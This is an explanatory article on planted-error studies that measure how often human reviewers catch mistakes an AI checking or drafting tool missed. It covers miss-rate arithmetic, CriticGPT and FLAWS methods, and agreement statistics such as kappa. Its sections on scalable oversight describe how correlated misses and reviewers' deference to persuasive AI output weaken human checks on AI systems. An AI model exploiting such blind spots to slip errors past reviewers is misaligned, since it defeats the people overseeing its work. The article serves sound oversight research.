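# Planted-error studies of whether people catch what an AI assistant missed

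## What is the chance that a person catches what an assistant missed, and why does average accuracy hide it?

In planted-error studies, researchers put known mistakes into a piece of work and record who finds them. When an AI tool and a person both check the work, these studies can measure how often the person catches mistakes the tool missed. The evidence so far comes from breast X-rays, messages to patients, program code, scientific papers and legal documents.

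A software team is a typical setting. A programmer submits a code change, an AI tool comments on four lines, and a colleague deals with the comments, glances over the rest and approves the change. The AI company Anthropic sells a tool of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, several AI agents check the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, and a further step filters out false alarms. The tool posts the remaining findings as comments on the relevant lines, or a short confirmation if the agents find nothing. It does not approve changes, which is "still a human call", as Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts it. If the agents overlook a fault, only the colleague is left to catch it, after reading either a list of other faults or a note reporting none.

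In this section, the assistant is the AI tool, whether it checks material for a person or drafts it, and the reviewer is the person who makes the final check. A planted error is one that an experimenter puts into the material on purpose to score who detects it. For example, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by inserting a mistake and others by deleting information. A natural error is one that arose in ordinary work.

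A miss is a real error that an assistant or a reviewer does not report or correct. If the assistant wrote the draft, any error still in it when it reaches the reviewer counts as the assistant's miss. These errors can be hard to see for different reasons. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, and errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. A lawyer can look up the citation but can find the missing precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it.

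Two rates describe what gets past both checkers. The conditional miss rate is the share of the assistant's misses that the reviewer misses too. The joint miss rate is the share of all errors that both miss. A simple identity connects them:

joint miss rate = assistant's miss rate × conditional miss rate

This holds for any assistant and any reviewer. If the assistant misses *M* of *N* errors, and the reviewer misses *J* of those *M*, then the share that both miss is *J*/*N* = (*M*/*N*) × (*J*/*M*).

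### Three outcomes with the same accuracies

Suppose an experimenter plants 200 errors. The assistant misses 40 of them (20%), and a reviewer working without seeing the assistant's output misses 60 (30%). An ordinary accuracy report would include these figures but not how many of the assistant's 40 misses the reviewer also missed.

To measure this chance, the experimenter has to score both checkers on each error and sort the errors into a four-cell table: both caught it, only the assistant did, only the reviewer did, or neither did. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) want hospitals to compile the same kind of record for clinicians and a language model before adopting the model. The paper's term for errors that neither catches is "shared error".

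If the assistant and the reviewer fail independently of each other, 12 errors escape both.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant catches | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Assistant misses | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The conditional miss rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, the same as the reviewer's miss rate on the whole set. The joint miss rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%.

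Now let the reviewer stumble over many of the errors that also defeat the assistant, so that both miss 30.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant catches | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Assistant misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The conditional miss rate is now 75% and the joint miss rate is 15%. The reviewer still catches 140 errors, but the assistant also caught 130 of those, so the reviewer adds only ten.

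A reviewer who is strong where the assistant is weak would produce a very different table, with only 4 errors in the shared cell.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant catches | 104 | 56 | 160 |
| Assistant misses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Here the conditional miss rate is 10% and the joint miss rate 2%.

In every case the assistant is 80% accurate and the reviewer 70%, but if someone merges the two lists and corrects every error on them, between 2% and 15% of the errors remain, depending on the case. The two accuracies allow an even wider range. The reviewer's 60 misses could include none of the assistant's 40 or all of them, so the conditional miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

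Average accuracy can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between assistants. Amoei and colleagues point out that two models can both be 90% accurate while one fails exactly where the clinicians fail and the other catches what the clinicians miss. A more accurate assistant can also leave more errors uncaught. If an assistant misses 50 errors and the reviewer catches 45 of them, 5 remain. If another assistant misses only 40 but the reviewer also misses 30 of those, 30 remain.

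### What multiplication takes for granted

The identity uses the reviewer's miss rate on the 40 errors that the assistant missed. Multiplying the two average miss rates (20% × 30% = 6%) uses the reviewer's miss rate on all 200 errors instead. This assumes independence, meaning that the assistant's misses are no harder or easier for the reviewer to catch than the other errors. The result is right for the first table but wrong for the other two.

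Independence is a strong assumption, and keeping the two checkers apart does not make it true. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explained why with a model of two procedures that search the same computer program for faults. In the model, each fault has a difficulty for each procedure, which is the probability that the procedure misses it. Variation in difficulty between faults is enough to make the two procedures tend to miss the same ones.

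Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are easy and 100 are hard. The assistant misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for a total of 60. Suppose also that the two never communicate and that they fail independently within each group, so their miss rates can be multiplied there. On average, they will both miss 0.5 of the easy errors (100 × 5% × 10%) and 17.5 of the hard ones (100 × 35% × 50%). That makes 18, which is 50% more than the 12 that the shortcut predicts, and the conditional miss rate is 45% (18 of 40) instead of 30%.

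The assistant's misses are a skewed sample, since 35 of the 40 come from the hard group, where the reviewer misses half the errors. Neither checker has influenced the other.

The skew can also help. If the reviewer's two rates were swapped, so that the reviewer missed half of the errors that are easy for the assistant and only 10% of the hard ones, the expected number of shared misses would drop to 6 and the conditional miss rate to 15%. Littlewood and colleagues proved the general rule that two procedures both miss a fault more often than the product of their miss rates if and only if faults that are harder for one tend to be harder for the other (in statistical terms, if the covariance of the two difficulties is positive). They thought that combining procedures aimed at different kinds of fault might well produce fewer shared misses than independence would.

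A second check can add almost nothing when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) considers an AI that writes code and an AI reviewer from the same model family, with no person involved. It argues that when two checkers' errors are correlated, their joint miss rate approaches that of either checker alone instead of the product of the two rates. If the two rates differ, the joint rate can't exceed the lower one. In the 200-error example, that limit is 20%, reached if the reviewer catches none of the assistant's 40 misses.

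### Unaided and aided review

All three tables describe unaided review, in which the reviewer doesn't see the assistant's output. At work the reviewer usually does see it, which is aided review. It is easy to confuse whether a person working alone would miss the same errors as the assistant with whether the person misses them after reading the assistant's output, but the two questions need separate figures.

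Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, discuss breast screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray for a human reader. The reader can examine the film alone and form a view before looking at the marks and reconsidering, which best protects the reader's own judgement. Looking at the film and marks together is quicker but lets the marks influence the reading. Strigini and colleagues doubted that instructions alone would keep readers to the slower method, since a reader might switch to the quicker one without noticing. They also warned against assuming that people who receive wrong output perform the same as people who receive none.

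Their model for aided review splits the reviewer's failures according to what the assistant did. In the terms used here:

reviewer's aided miss rate = (share of errors the assistant catches × reviewer's miss rate on those) + (share the assistant misses × conditional miss rate)

The term before the plus sign covers errors that the assistant correctly flagged but the reviewer dismissed. The term after it is the joint miss rate, which is all that remains if the reviewer accepts every correct flag.

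Suppose the reviewer in the first table sees the assistant's output and accepts all 160 correct flags, but reads the unflagged passages less closely and misses 20 of the 40 errors the assistant missed, up from 12 unaided. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, which would look like a clear success in a before-and-after comparison. But the conditional miss rate rises from 30% to 50%, and the joint miss rate from 6% to 10%. Eight more errors stay in the material than if the reviewer had worked alone and someone had then merged their list with the assistant's.

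These figures are invented, and experiments would have to show whether real reviewers behave this way. But they illustrate why overall accuracy is the wrong measure to watch. More generally, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that assistance can raise people's overall accuracy while lowering it on the items that the AI got wrong. They therefore define accuracy on those items separately for unaided and aided review. Where missing an error is the only way to be wrong, the conditional miss rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

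Testing reviewers without the assistant is still useful because it shows what they could contribute, but only testing them with it shows what they actually contribute in a given way of working. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's answer, and hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. Breast-screening researchers have likewise compared readers with and without a machine's prompts.

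### Why the leftover errors matter for oversight

Expert time is scarce, and AI systems now produce work faster than experts can read it. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that "human review will become the bottleneck" if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude generates it. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which one early definition describes as making effective use of limited human supervision when training AI systems.

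An obvious response is to give human raters an AI assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), treats this as one form of "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems that may come to exceed human experts. Human judgements are used to train those systems, so a new system can learn an error that the assistant and the rater share. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the benefit of having a person there.

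Heavy workload has the same effect. The Conversation's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026) reports that expert reviewers were overloaded in the organisations its authors spoke with. It warns that if they resign, their successors may be junior staff who trust AI-generated content more readily and sign it off quickly.

Time saved is thus only part of what matters about an assistant. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six, saving another twenty-eight minutes but sending out the brief with both errors. An organisation that asks its experts to rely on an assistant is betting that they will be as accurate as the first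 analyst and nearly as fast as the second. The bet is sound only if the errors the assistant leaves are ones its experts still catch.

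## How does a planted-error study work, step by step?

If both the assistant and the reviewer miss a natural error, it goes out with the finished work and nobody records it. A few of these errors come to light later, through a crash or a complaint, but the rest stay hidden. Researchers therefore can't use ordinary records to fill in the cell of the four-cell table for errors that both missed.

An OpenAI team met this limit when it tested an AI tool that checks code changes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) measured how many known issues the tool could find again as they reduced its computing budget. The known issues were comments from an earlier AI model that people had verified. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the set "only includes issues humans have already identified", so it could not include a bug that both the earlier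 model and the people had overlooked.

Planting gets around the problem. The experimenter writes down every error before anyone starts checking, so an error that nobody reports still counts.

### Why the overlap between two checkers is not enough

There is a well-known way to estimate what two searches both missed without planting anything. Ecologists use capture-recapture to count fish in a pond: they net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the pond. Applied to errors, the calculation is:

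estimated total = assistant's finds × reviewer's finds ÷ finds in common

In the earlier 200-error example, the assistant finds 160 errors and the reviewer finds 140. When the two miss errors independently, 112 errors are found by both, and the formula gives exactly 200. The formula gives the wrong total in the other two cases.

| | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
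|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 112 | 200 | 12 | 12 |
| Many shared misses | 130 | 172 | 2 | 30 |
| Few shared misses | 104 | 215 | 19 | 4 |

When the assistant and the reviewer miss many of the same errors, the assistant has found 130 of the 140 errors the reviewer found, or 93%. The formula is based on the assumption that those 140 are a fair sample of all errors, so it gives 93% as the assistant's overall detection rate. The true rate is 80%. The estimate is too high because the errors the reviewer finds are mostly ones that are easy for the assistant too.

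The data can't show whether the two checkers catch errors independently. There are three counts (errors found by both, by the assistant only and by the reviewer only), and all three are needed to estimate the three unknowns: the total number of errors and the two catch rates. No count is left over to test independence. A third checker would supply more counts and could expose some of the dependence, but not the errors that are hard for all three. Worse, checkers who miss the same errors can turn in nearly the same list, which is the most reassuring result because it suggests they found nearly everything.

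### Choosing clean material

A study starts with work that should contain no errors of its own. If a paper already has a serious mistake, an assistant may report that mistake instead of the planted one, and a scorer who knows only about the planted error will record a miss and a false alarm. To reduce this risk, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference for *FLAWS*, their test of how well language models find errors in scientific papers. They also used only papers first posted online after January 2025, because a model trained on the original might recognise the change from memory. This left 623 papers.

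An accepted paper may still contain errors that its referees missed. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reviewer can also miss serious faults in ChatGPT answers. Among answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", a second contractor working without AI help found serious fault with 6%. When the second contractor could read an AI model's report of a problem, the figure was 24%, but this covers only answers that the model had flagged.

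The practical remedy is to have an expert judge whether each unexpected finding is a natural error or a false alarm. Natural errors that nobody notices stay in the material, but they have little effect on the estimate, which counts only planted errors.

### Deciding which errors to plant

The experimenter then lists the kinds of error to plant and how many of each. Four broad kinds are useful in most fields:

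- wrong values, such as a dose of 50 mg that should be 5 mg
- faulty logic, such as a causal conclusion from a mere correlation
- omissions, such as a missing allergy warning
- contradictions, such as a contract with two different notice periods

Reviewers may catch some kinds of error much more often than others, so the overall conditional miss rate depends on the mix of errors planted. If a study reports the rate for each kind separately, readers can reweight the result to match the mix of errors in their own work.

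Xi and colleagues object that a fixed list covers only some possible mistakes and may have little to do with a paper's argument. They instead had a language model extract each paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them, which produces errors that matter to the paper. These errors aren't labelled by kind, so someone would have to classify them afterwards to learn which kinds people and assistants both miss.

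An error can also change kind by accident. Suppose an experimenter changes a sample size from 240 to 420 in the methods section but forgets the table that still gives 240. The wrong value now contradicts the table, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing two numbers without knowing anything about the subject. Xi and colleagues therefore let the model edit several passages to plant a single error.

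### Inserting the errors and checking them

Either people or AI models can write the errors. Models are much faster. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025. But an intended error may turn out to be harmless or even correct, so someone has to check it. Xi and colleagues had graduate-level researchers examine the errors in 29 papers, with two people judging each one independently. They accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT 5's.

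Reviewers may notice even a valid error because the style changes or the wording hints at the mistake. They would then be detecting the tampering rather than the error. It also helps to plant few errors in each document, because someone who has found six errors in a paper has good reason to expect a seventh, an expectation that most reviewers don't have. *FLAWS* has one error per paper, while Litvak's study averages ten.

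Planted errors must be hard enough that the assistant misses some of them, because the conditional miss rate is calculated only from the errors it misses. Xi and colleagues discarded errors that the model writing them judged too easy, or that a fresh copy of that model could find. This left only 39% of the errors written by Gemini and 7% of those written by GPT 5.

Such a strict filter keeps only the errors that one particular AI model missed. If errors that are hard for models tend to be hard for people too, the AI and human miss rates will both be higher than on the unfiltered set. Anyone who reports miss rates on filtered errors should also report how many errors the filter removed, as *FLAWS* does.

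### Deciding what counts as a catch

Researchers should settle on a written rule for what counts as a catch before they see any results. Otherwise, they could too easily choose whichever rule gives the most striking answer.

The loosest scoring rule credits a reviewer who rejects a flawed piece of work for any reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-checked solutions with marked errors, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI oversight for relying on such verdicts. A judge can reject a bad proof because of a step that was sound. A stricter rule requires the reviewer to point to the right passage, and an even stricter one also requires a correct account of what is wrong with it. If a planted error swaps two drug names and the reviewer comments that the sentence is "unclear", the reviewer has located the error but not explained it. Omissions need their own rule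 because they leave no passage to point to.

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often automate it. In *FLAWS*, a model could submit up to ten excerpts from a paper. A program compared their wording with the passages affected by the error, and a language model also judged whether they matched. A match by either method counted as a catch. Xi and colleagues compared this scoring with human judgement on 285 cases. The human judges disagreed on 32. On the other 253, the automatic score matched the human one 246 times. In the remaining seven cases, it counted six catches that the judges had not and missed one that they had counted.

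That is good agreement, but the comparison left out the 32 cases that people found hardest to score, and automatic scoring may well do worse on those. If the scorer wrongly credits the assistant with catching an error, that error is left out of the list of those the assistant missed. If it wrongly credits the reviewer, an error that both missed is counted as one the reviewer caught after the assistant missed it. People can check a random sample of the scores and every borderline case.

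### Running the assistant

Next, the experimenter fixes the assistant's model version, instructions and all other settings, then runs it on the material. These settings can greatly affect which errors the assistant leaves for the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues, for example, could instruct their tool to report anything from only the most critical problems to as many findings as possible. If a supplier updates the model halfway through the study, the recorded misses will come from more than one version of the assistant.

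Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so a single run partly reflects luck. Suppose an experimenter runs an assistant three times on the 200 errors. It misses 20 errors every time and another 30 in two runs out of three, for an average of 40 misses per run. Suppose too that the unaided reviewer misses 15 of the 20 constant misses and 9 of the 30 occasional ones. The conditional miss rate then depends on what the experimenter calls a miss:

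- 75% (15 of 20) if only errors missed in every run count
- 48% (24 of 50) if an error missed in any run counts
- 52.5% (21 of 40) if each error counts in proportion to how often the assistant missed it

An organisation that runs the assistant once per document needs the last figure. The choice is simpler in aided review, because each reviewer sees only one output and the study counts the errors missing from it.

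If the assistant's role is to draft the material rather than check it, the experimenter may not run the assistant at all, and may instead plant errors in a draft and present it as the assistant's work. Every planted error then counts as one the assistant missed, so the conditional and joint miss rates are equal.

### Assigning the reviewers

Reviewers then check the material, partly with the assistant's help and partly without it. A person who has already found an error will remember it, so showing everyone each item twice would distort the comparison. A common solution is to split the material in half. One group reviews the first half unaided and the second half aided, and another group does the reverse. Both conditions then cover every error, but no one sees the same item twice. The experimenter can compare how often aided and unaided reviewers miss the errors the assistant missed.

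Random assignment matters because if the stronger reviewers choose to work with the assistant, their skill will look like a benefit of the tool. The order of work also matters, since people who always do the aided half last may be tired by then. People who planted errors should not review them. Reviewers who know that the material contains planted errors may search harder than they normally would.

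The material should also include some clean items. A reviewer who marks every line as suspicious will miss nothing, and only the false alarms will reveal this strategy. Clean items also keep reviewers from learning to expect an error in every item. In aided review, the assistant should wrongly flag some clean items so that the study can measure how often reviewers accept false warnings.

### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

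OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT is an example of these steps in practice. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on ChatGPT's code so that the human raters whose judgements helped train ChatGPT would notice more bugs.

McAleese and colleagues took programming questions and answers from OpenAI's training data and paid contractors to tamper with the answers. The contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one as if they had just caught it in someone else's work. In one example, a Python function was supposed to return a list of separate empty lists. The tampered version returns a list whose entries are all the same empty list, so a change to one appears in all the others. The code runs, and its output looks right at first.

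To keep the bugs subtle, contractors had to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This was a fairly weak filter. If the attempts are independent, a bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches 80% of the time still passes 49% of the time. OpenAI also did not enforce the rule strictly. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for the critics and the research team to find. They updated the critic twice along the way, so the contractors did not write all the bugs against the same model.

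To check whether the tampering left obvious signs, the team trained other models to distinguish tampered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that no simple feature gave the bugs away.

Contractors then reviewed the code themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on a typical example. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each review had identified the inserted bug, without knowing who or what had written it. No one scored their own work.

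Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart but don't give the percentages. They attribute the contractors' lower rates mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also accept that some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to OpenAI's usual workforce and not to the best human reviewers.

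For aided review, contractors received a form containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

This last detail is the most interesting in the study for shared failure, because a reviewer usually has to add something to catch a bug that the assistant missed. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many of CriticGPT's misses the contractors caught, and we can't work it out from the similar totals. Suppose CriticGPT and the team each miss 20 bugs out of 100. The contractors may have caught none of CriticGPT's 20 misses and deleted no correct comments, for a conditional miss rate of 100%, or they may have caught eight and deleted eight correct comments about other bugs, for a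 rate of 60%.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the study's best-known number, and it is a preference rate, though readers can easily mistake it for a catch rate. When other contractors compared two reviews of the same code, they preferred the aided one in 60.4% of cases. They may prefer a review because it is clearer or less fussy, even if it misses the same bug. The paper gives a range of 58.0% to 62.8%, which is a 69% confidence interval. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%.

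### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

The 60.4% comes from a second set of code with natural bugs, which were mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had noticed and described during OpenAI's normal work. McAleese and colleagues found that people wrote complete reviews more often on this set than on the inserted bugs, which were more severe on average. The researchers expected this, since a person had already caught every natural bug once.

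The inserted bugs may not resemble ChatGPT's own mistakes, because contractors invented them. The natural bugs are ChatGPT's own, but that set includes only the ones the original raters caught, and the bugs they missed matter most for oversight.

The difference between inserted and natural bugs also affected CriticGPT, which had trained mostly on tampered code. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its basic version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues got more complete reviews by generating 28 reviews of each piece of code and choosing one with a formula that could favour longer reviews. But longer reviews also contained more false claims, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

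Despite these problems, the team had good reasons to plant bugs. Contractors agreed with each other much more often when they had a known bug to look for than when they judged a review's overall quality. Without a known bug, they could judge a review by its style or miss what it had left out.

A smaller experiment in the same paper used natural errors that automatic tests, rather than people, had found. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Comments from an early AI critic did not help them significantly. Automatic tests can catch errors that every human reader overlooks, but few fields have such tests, and a failed test does not locate the mistake.

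### What has changed since CriticGPT

The study is now more useful as an example of method than as a measure of current AI. CriticGPT commented on short pieces of code without looking at the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues write that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their newer tool can read a whole repository and run the code, and with that access it found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

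They also tuned the tool to leave out uncertain findings, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, and accepted that it would find somewhat fewer real bugs. The errors left for the reviewer therefore include some that the model might have reported under other settings, and a study of CriticGPT-style comments would not show how people deal with those errors.

Studies have moved from having people write the errors to having models write them. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's own mistakes. *FLAWS* used models without special training to insert its errors. *FindTheFlaws* used models to write some of its errors, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

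Companies also have far more data from everyday use. By October 2025, OpenAI's tool was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, and programmers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. These figures describe only the problems the tool reported. Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer approved changes now need later fixes, which would be some evidence about what the tool and the programmers both missed. They give no number, and any count of later fixes would leave out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

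## Which statistics show that two checkers fail together?

Researchers often summarize a four-cell table with a single statistic, but two common statistics can rank the same pair of studies in opposite orders.

Most of the examples below use the earlier table with many shared misses. The assistant misses 40 of the 200 errors, and the reviewer misses 60, including 30 that the assistant also misses. Both catch the same 130.

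### Error consistency

Error consistency comes from vision research. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) examined whether image-recognition networks work the way people do. Accuracy can't show this, so they used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, and calculated it on whether each answer was right or wrong rather than on the answers themselves.

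The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of items on which both checkers are right or both are wrong. Here that share is (130 + 30) ÷ 200 = 0.80.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two checkers who are usually right will usually be right together. Independent checkers with these accuracies would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the errors and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so their expected agreement is 0.62.

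Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

Kappa is 0 when the checkers agree as often as chance predicts, 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and negative when they tend to fail on different items. For the earlier table with four shared misses, kappa is −0.21.

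Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of sixteen categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. The two networks mostly failed on the same pictures, but not on the ones people found difficult.

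### Other statistics from the same table

The same four counts yield several other measures.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 30 ÷ 200 | 0.15 | The share of errors that get past both |
| Ratio to independence | 0.15 ÷ 0.06 | 2.5 | How many times more shared misses there are than chance predicts |
| Phi correlation | (0.15 − 0.06) ÷ √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) | 0.49 | How closely one checker's misses track the other's |
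| Odds ratio | (130 × 30) ÷ (30 × 10) | 13 | How much the odds of a reviewer miss rise when the assistant has missed |
| Kappa | 0.18 ÷ 0.38 | 0.47 | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum |
| Conditional miss rate | 30 ÷ 40 | 0.75 | How often the reviewer misses what the assistant left |

When the assistant misses an error, the reviewer's odds of missing it too are 30 to 10, or 3. When the assistant catches an error, those odds are 30 to 130, or about 0.23. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 13.

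Each measure of association has a drawback. The ratio to independence has a maximum that depends on the miss rates. If the reviewer misses half of all errors, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if the reviewer misses everything the assistant missed. The odds ratio has no maximum, but it is very unstable when the reviewer catches only a few of the assistant's misses, and infinite when the reviewer catches none. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient for right-or-wrong data, equals kappa when the two miss rates are the same. Like kappa, it has a lower maximum when they differ.

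### Why kappa cannot replace the conditional miss rate

Suppose another study plants 1,000 errors. The assistant and the reviewer miss 100 each, and 53 of these are the same errors.

| | 200-error study | 1,000-error study |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Phi correlation | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Ratio to independence | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Odds ratio | 13 | 20 |
| Conditional miss rate | 75% | 53% |
| Joint miss rate | 15% | 5.3% |

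Kappa is nearly identical in the two studies, but the reviewer in the 1,000-error study catches almost half of the errors the assistant missed, compared with a quarter for the reviewer in the 200-error study. The ratio to independence and the odds ratio are even more misleading, since both are higher in the 1,000-error study, where the reviewer does better.

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the same amount of it can accompany very different miss rates. When both checkers have the same miss rate, the relationship is simple:

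conditional miss rate = miss rate + kappa × (1 − miss rate)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their kappa is 0.48, the conditional miss rate is 53%, meaning that each checker misses 53% of the errors the other missed. With the same kappa and a miss rate of 50%, the conditional miss rate would be 74%.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish between the two checkers, although they have different jobs. In the 200-error study, the reviewer misses 75% of the errors the assistant missed, while the assistant misses only 50% of those the reviewer missed (30 of 60), but kappa is the same in both directions.

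Kappa and the odds ratio also depend on which items are counted. Suppose the 200-error study also contains 800 clean passages, and both checkers correctly leave all of them alone. Counting these as items that both got right raises kappa from 0.47 to 0.58 and the odds ratio from 13 to 93, even though the reviewer still misses 30 of the 40 errors the assistant missed. Researchers who report kappa should therefore state whether they calculated it from planted errors only.

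None of this makes kappa useless. If a paper gives kappa for the planted errors and both miss rates, a reader can recover the conditional miss rate:

conditional miss rate = reviewer's miss rate + kappa × (1 − expected agreement) ÷ (2 × assistant's miss rate)

For the 200-error study, this is 0.30 + 0.47 × 0.38 ÷ 0.40, or 75%. A paper that gives only kappa doesn't contain enough information to calculate this.

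### How unequal accuracy limits kappa

Kappa can reach 1 only if the two checkers miss exactly the same errors, which is impossible if one misses more than the other. In the 200-error study, the assistant missed 40 errors. If the reviewer missed all 40 of those too, observed agreement would be (140 + 40) ÷ 200 = 0.90, and kappa would be at its maximum of 0.28 ÷ 0.38 = 0.74.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that earlier research compared people and image models with very different accuracies, so some of its low values were unavoidable.

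One way to interpret kappa is to assume that the reviewer copies the assistant's result, right or wrong, on some randomly chosen errors and works independently on the rest. If the two have equal accuracy, kappa equals the share of results copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa equals that share multiplied by a factor that accounts for the difference.

In the 200-error study, the factor is 0.84 and the copied share is 56%. The copied share equals the reviewer's miss rate on errors the assistant missed (75%) minus its miss rate on errors the assistant caught (19%). If the assistant were copying the reviewer instead, the share would be 43%. Copying is only a way to picture the number, since checkers can produce the same table without any contact.

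Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. The mismatch factor then disappears, and kappa equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. A planted-error study could do this by planting errors that unaided reviewers miss half the time. That mix of errors might be much harder to catch than the errors in the reviewers' normal work, though, so the conditional miss rate would not apply directly to that work.

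The cap still affects recent work. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on silhouettes of objects and compared their answers with those ten people had given in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the error consistency that people have with one another. All four were commercial, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties and that the gap is not an artefact of measurement.

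The cap could still explain part of the gap. People recognised about 75% of the silhouettes in the original experiment. A model that recognised 95% would fail too rarely to match all their failures, so its kappa with a typical person could not exceed 0.27. A low kappa would then mostly reflect how rarely the model fails. The four models that matched people are more informative, because they show that a model can beat human accuracy and still tend to fail where people do. However, the task was naming shapes, not finding mistakes in someone's work.

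### How precise kappa is

Researchers long reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues add one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the study's own data. For the 200-error study, a computer would draw 200 errors at random from the original 200, along with both checkers' results for each. It would put each error back after drawing it, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. The computer would then calculate kappa, repeat the process many times, and take the middle 95% of the kappa values as the confidence interval.

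Confidence intervals for kappa are wide. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items. For the 200-error study, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.61. When Klein and colleagues applied bootstrapping to two well-known comparisons of human and machine vision, the general difference between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

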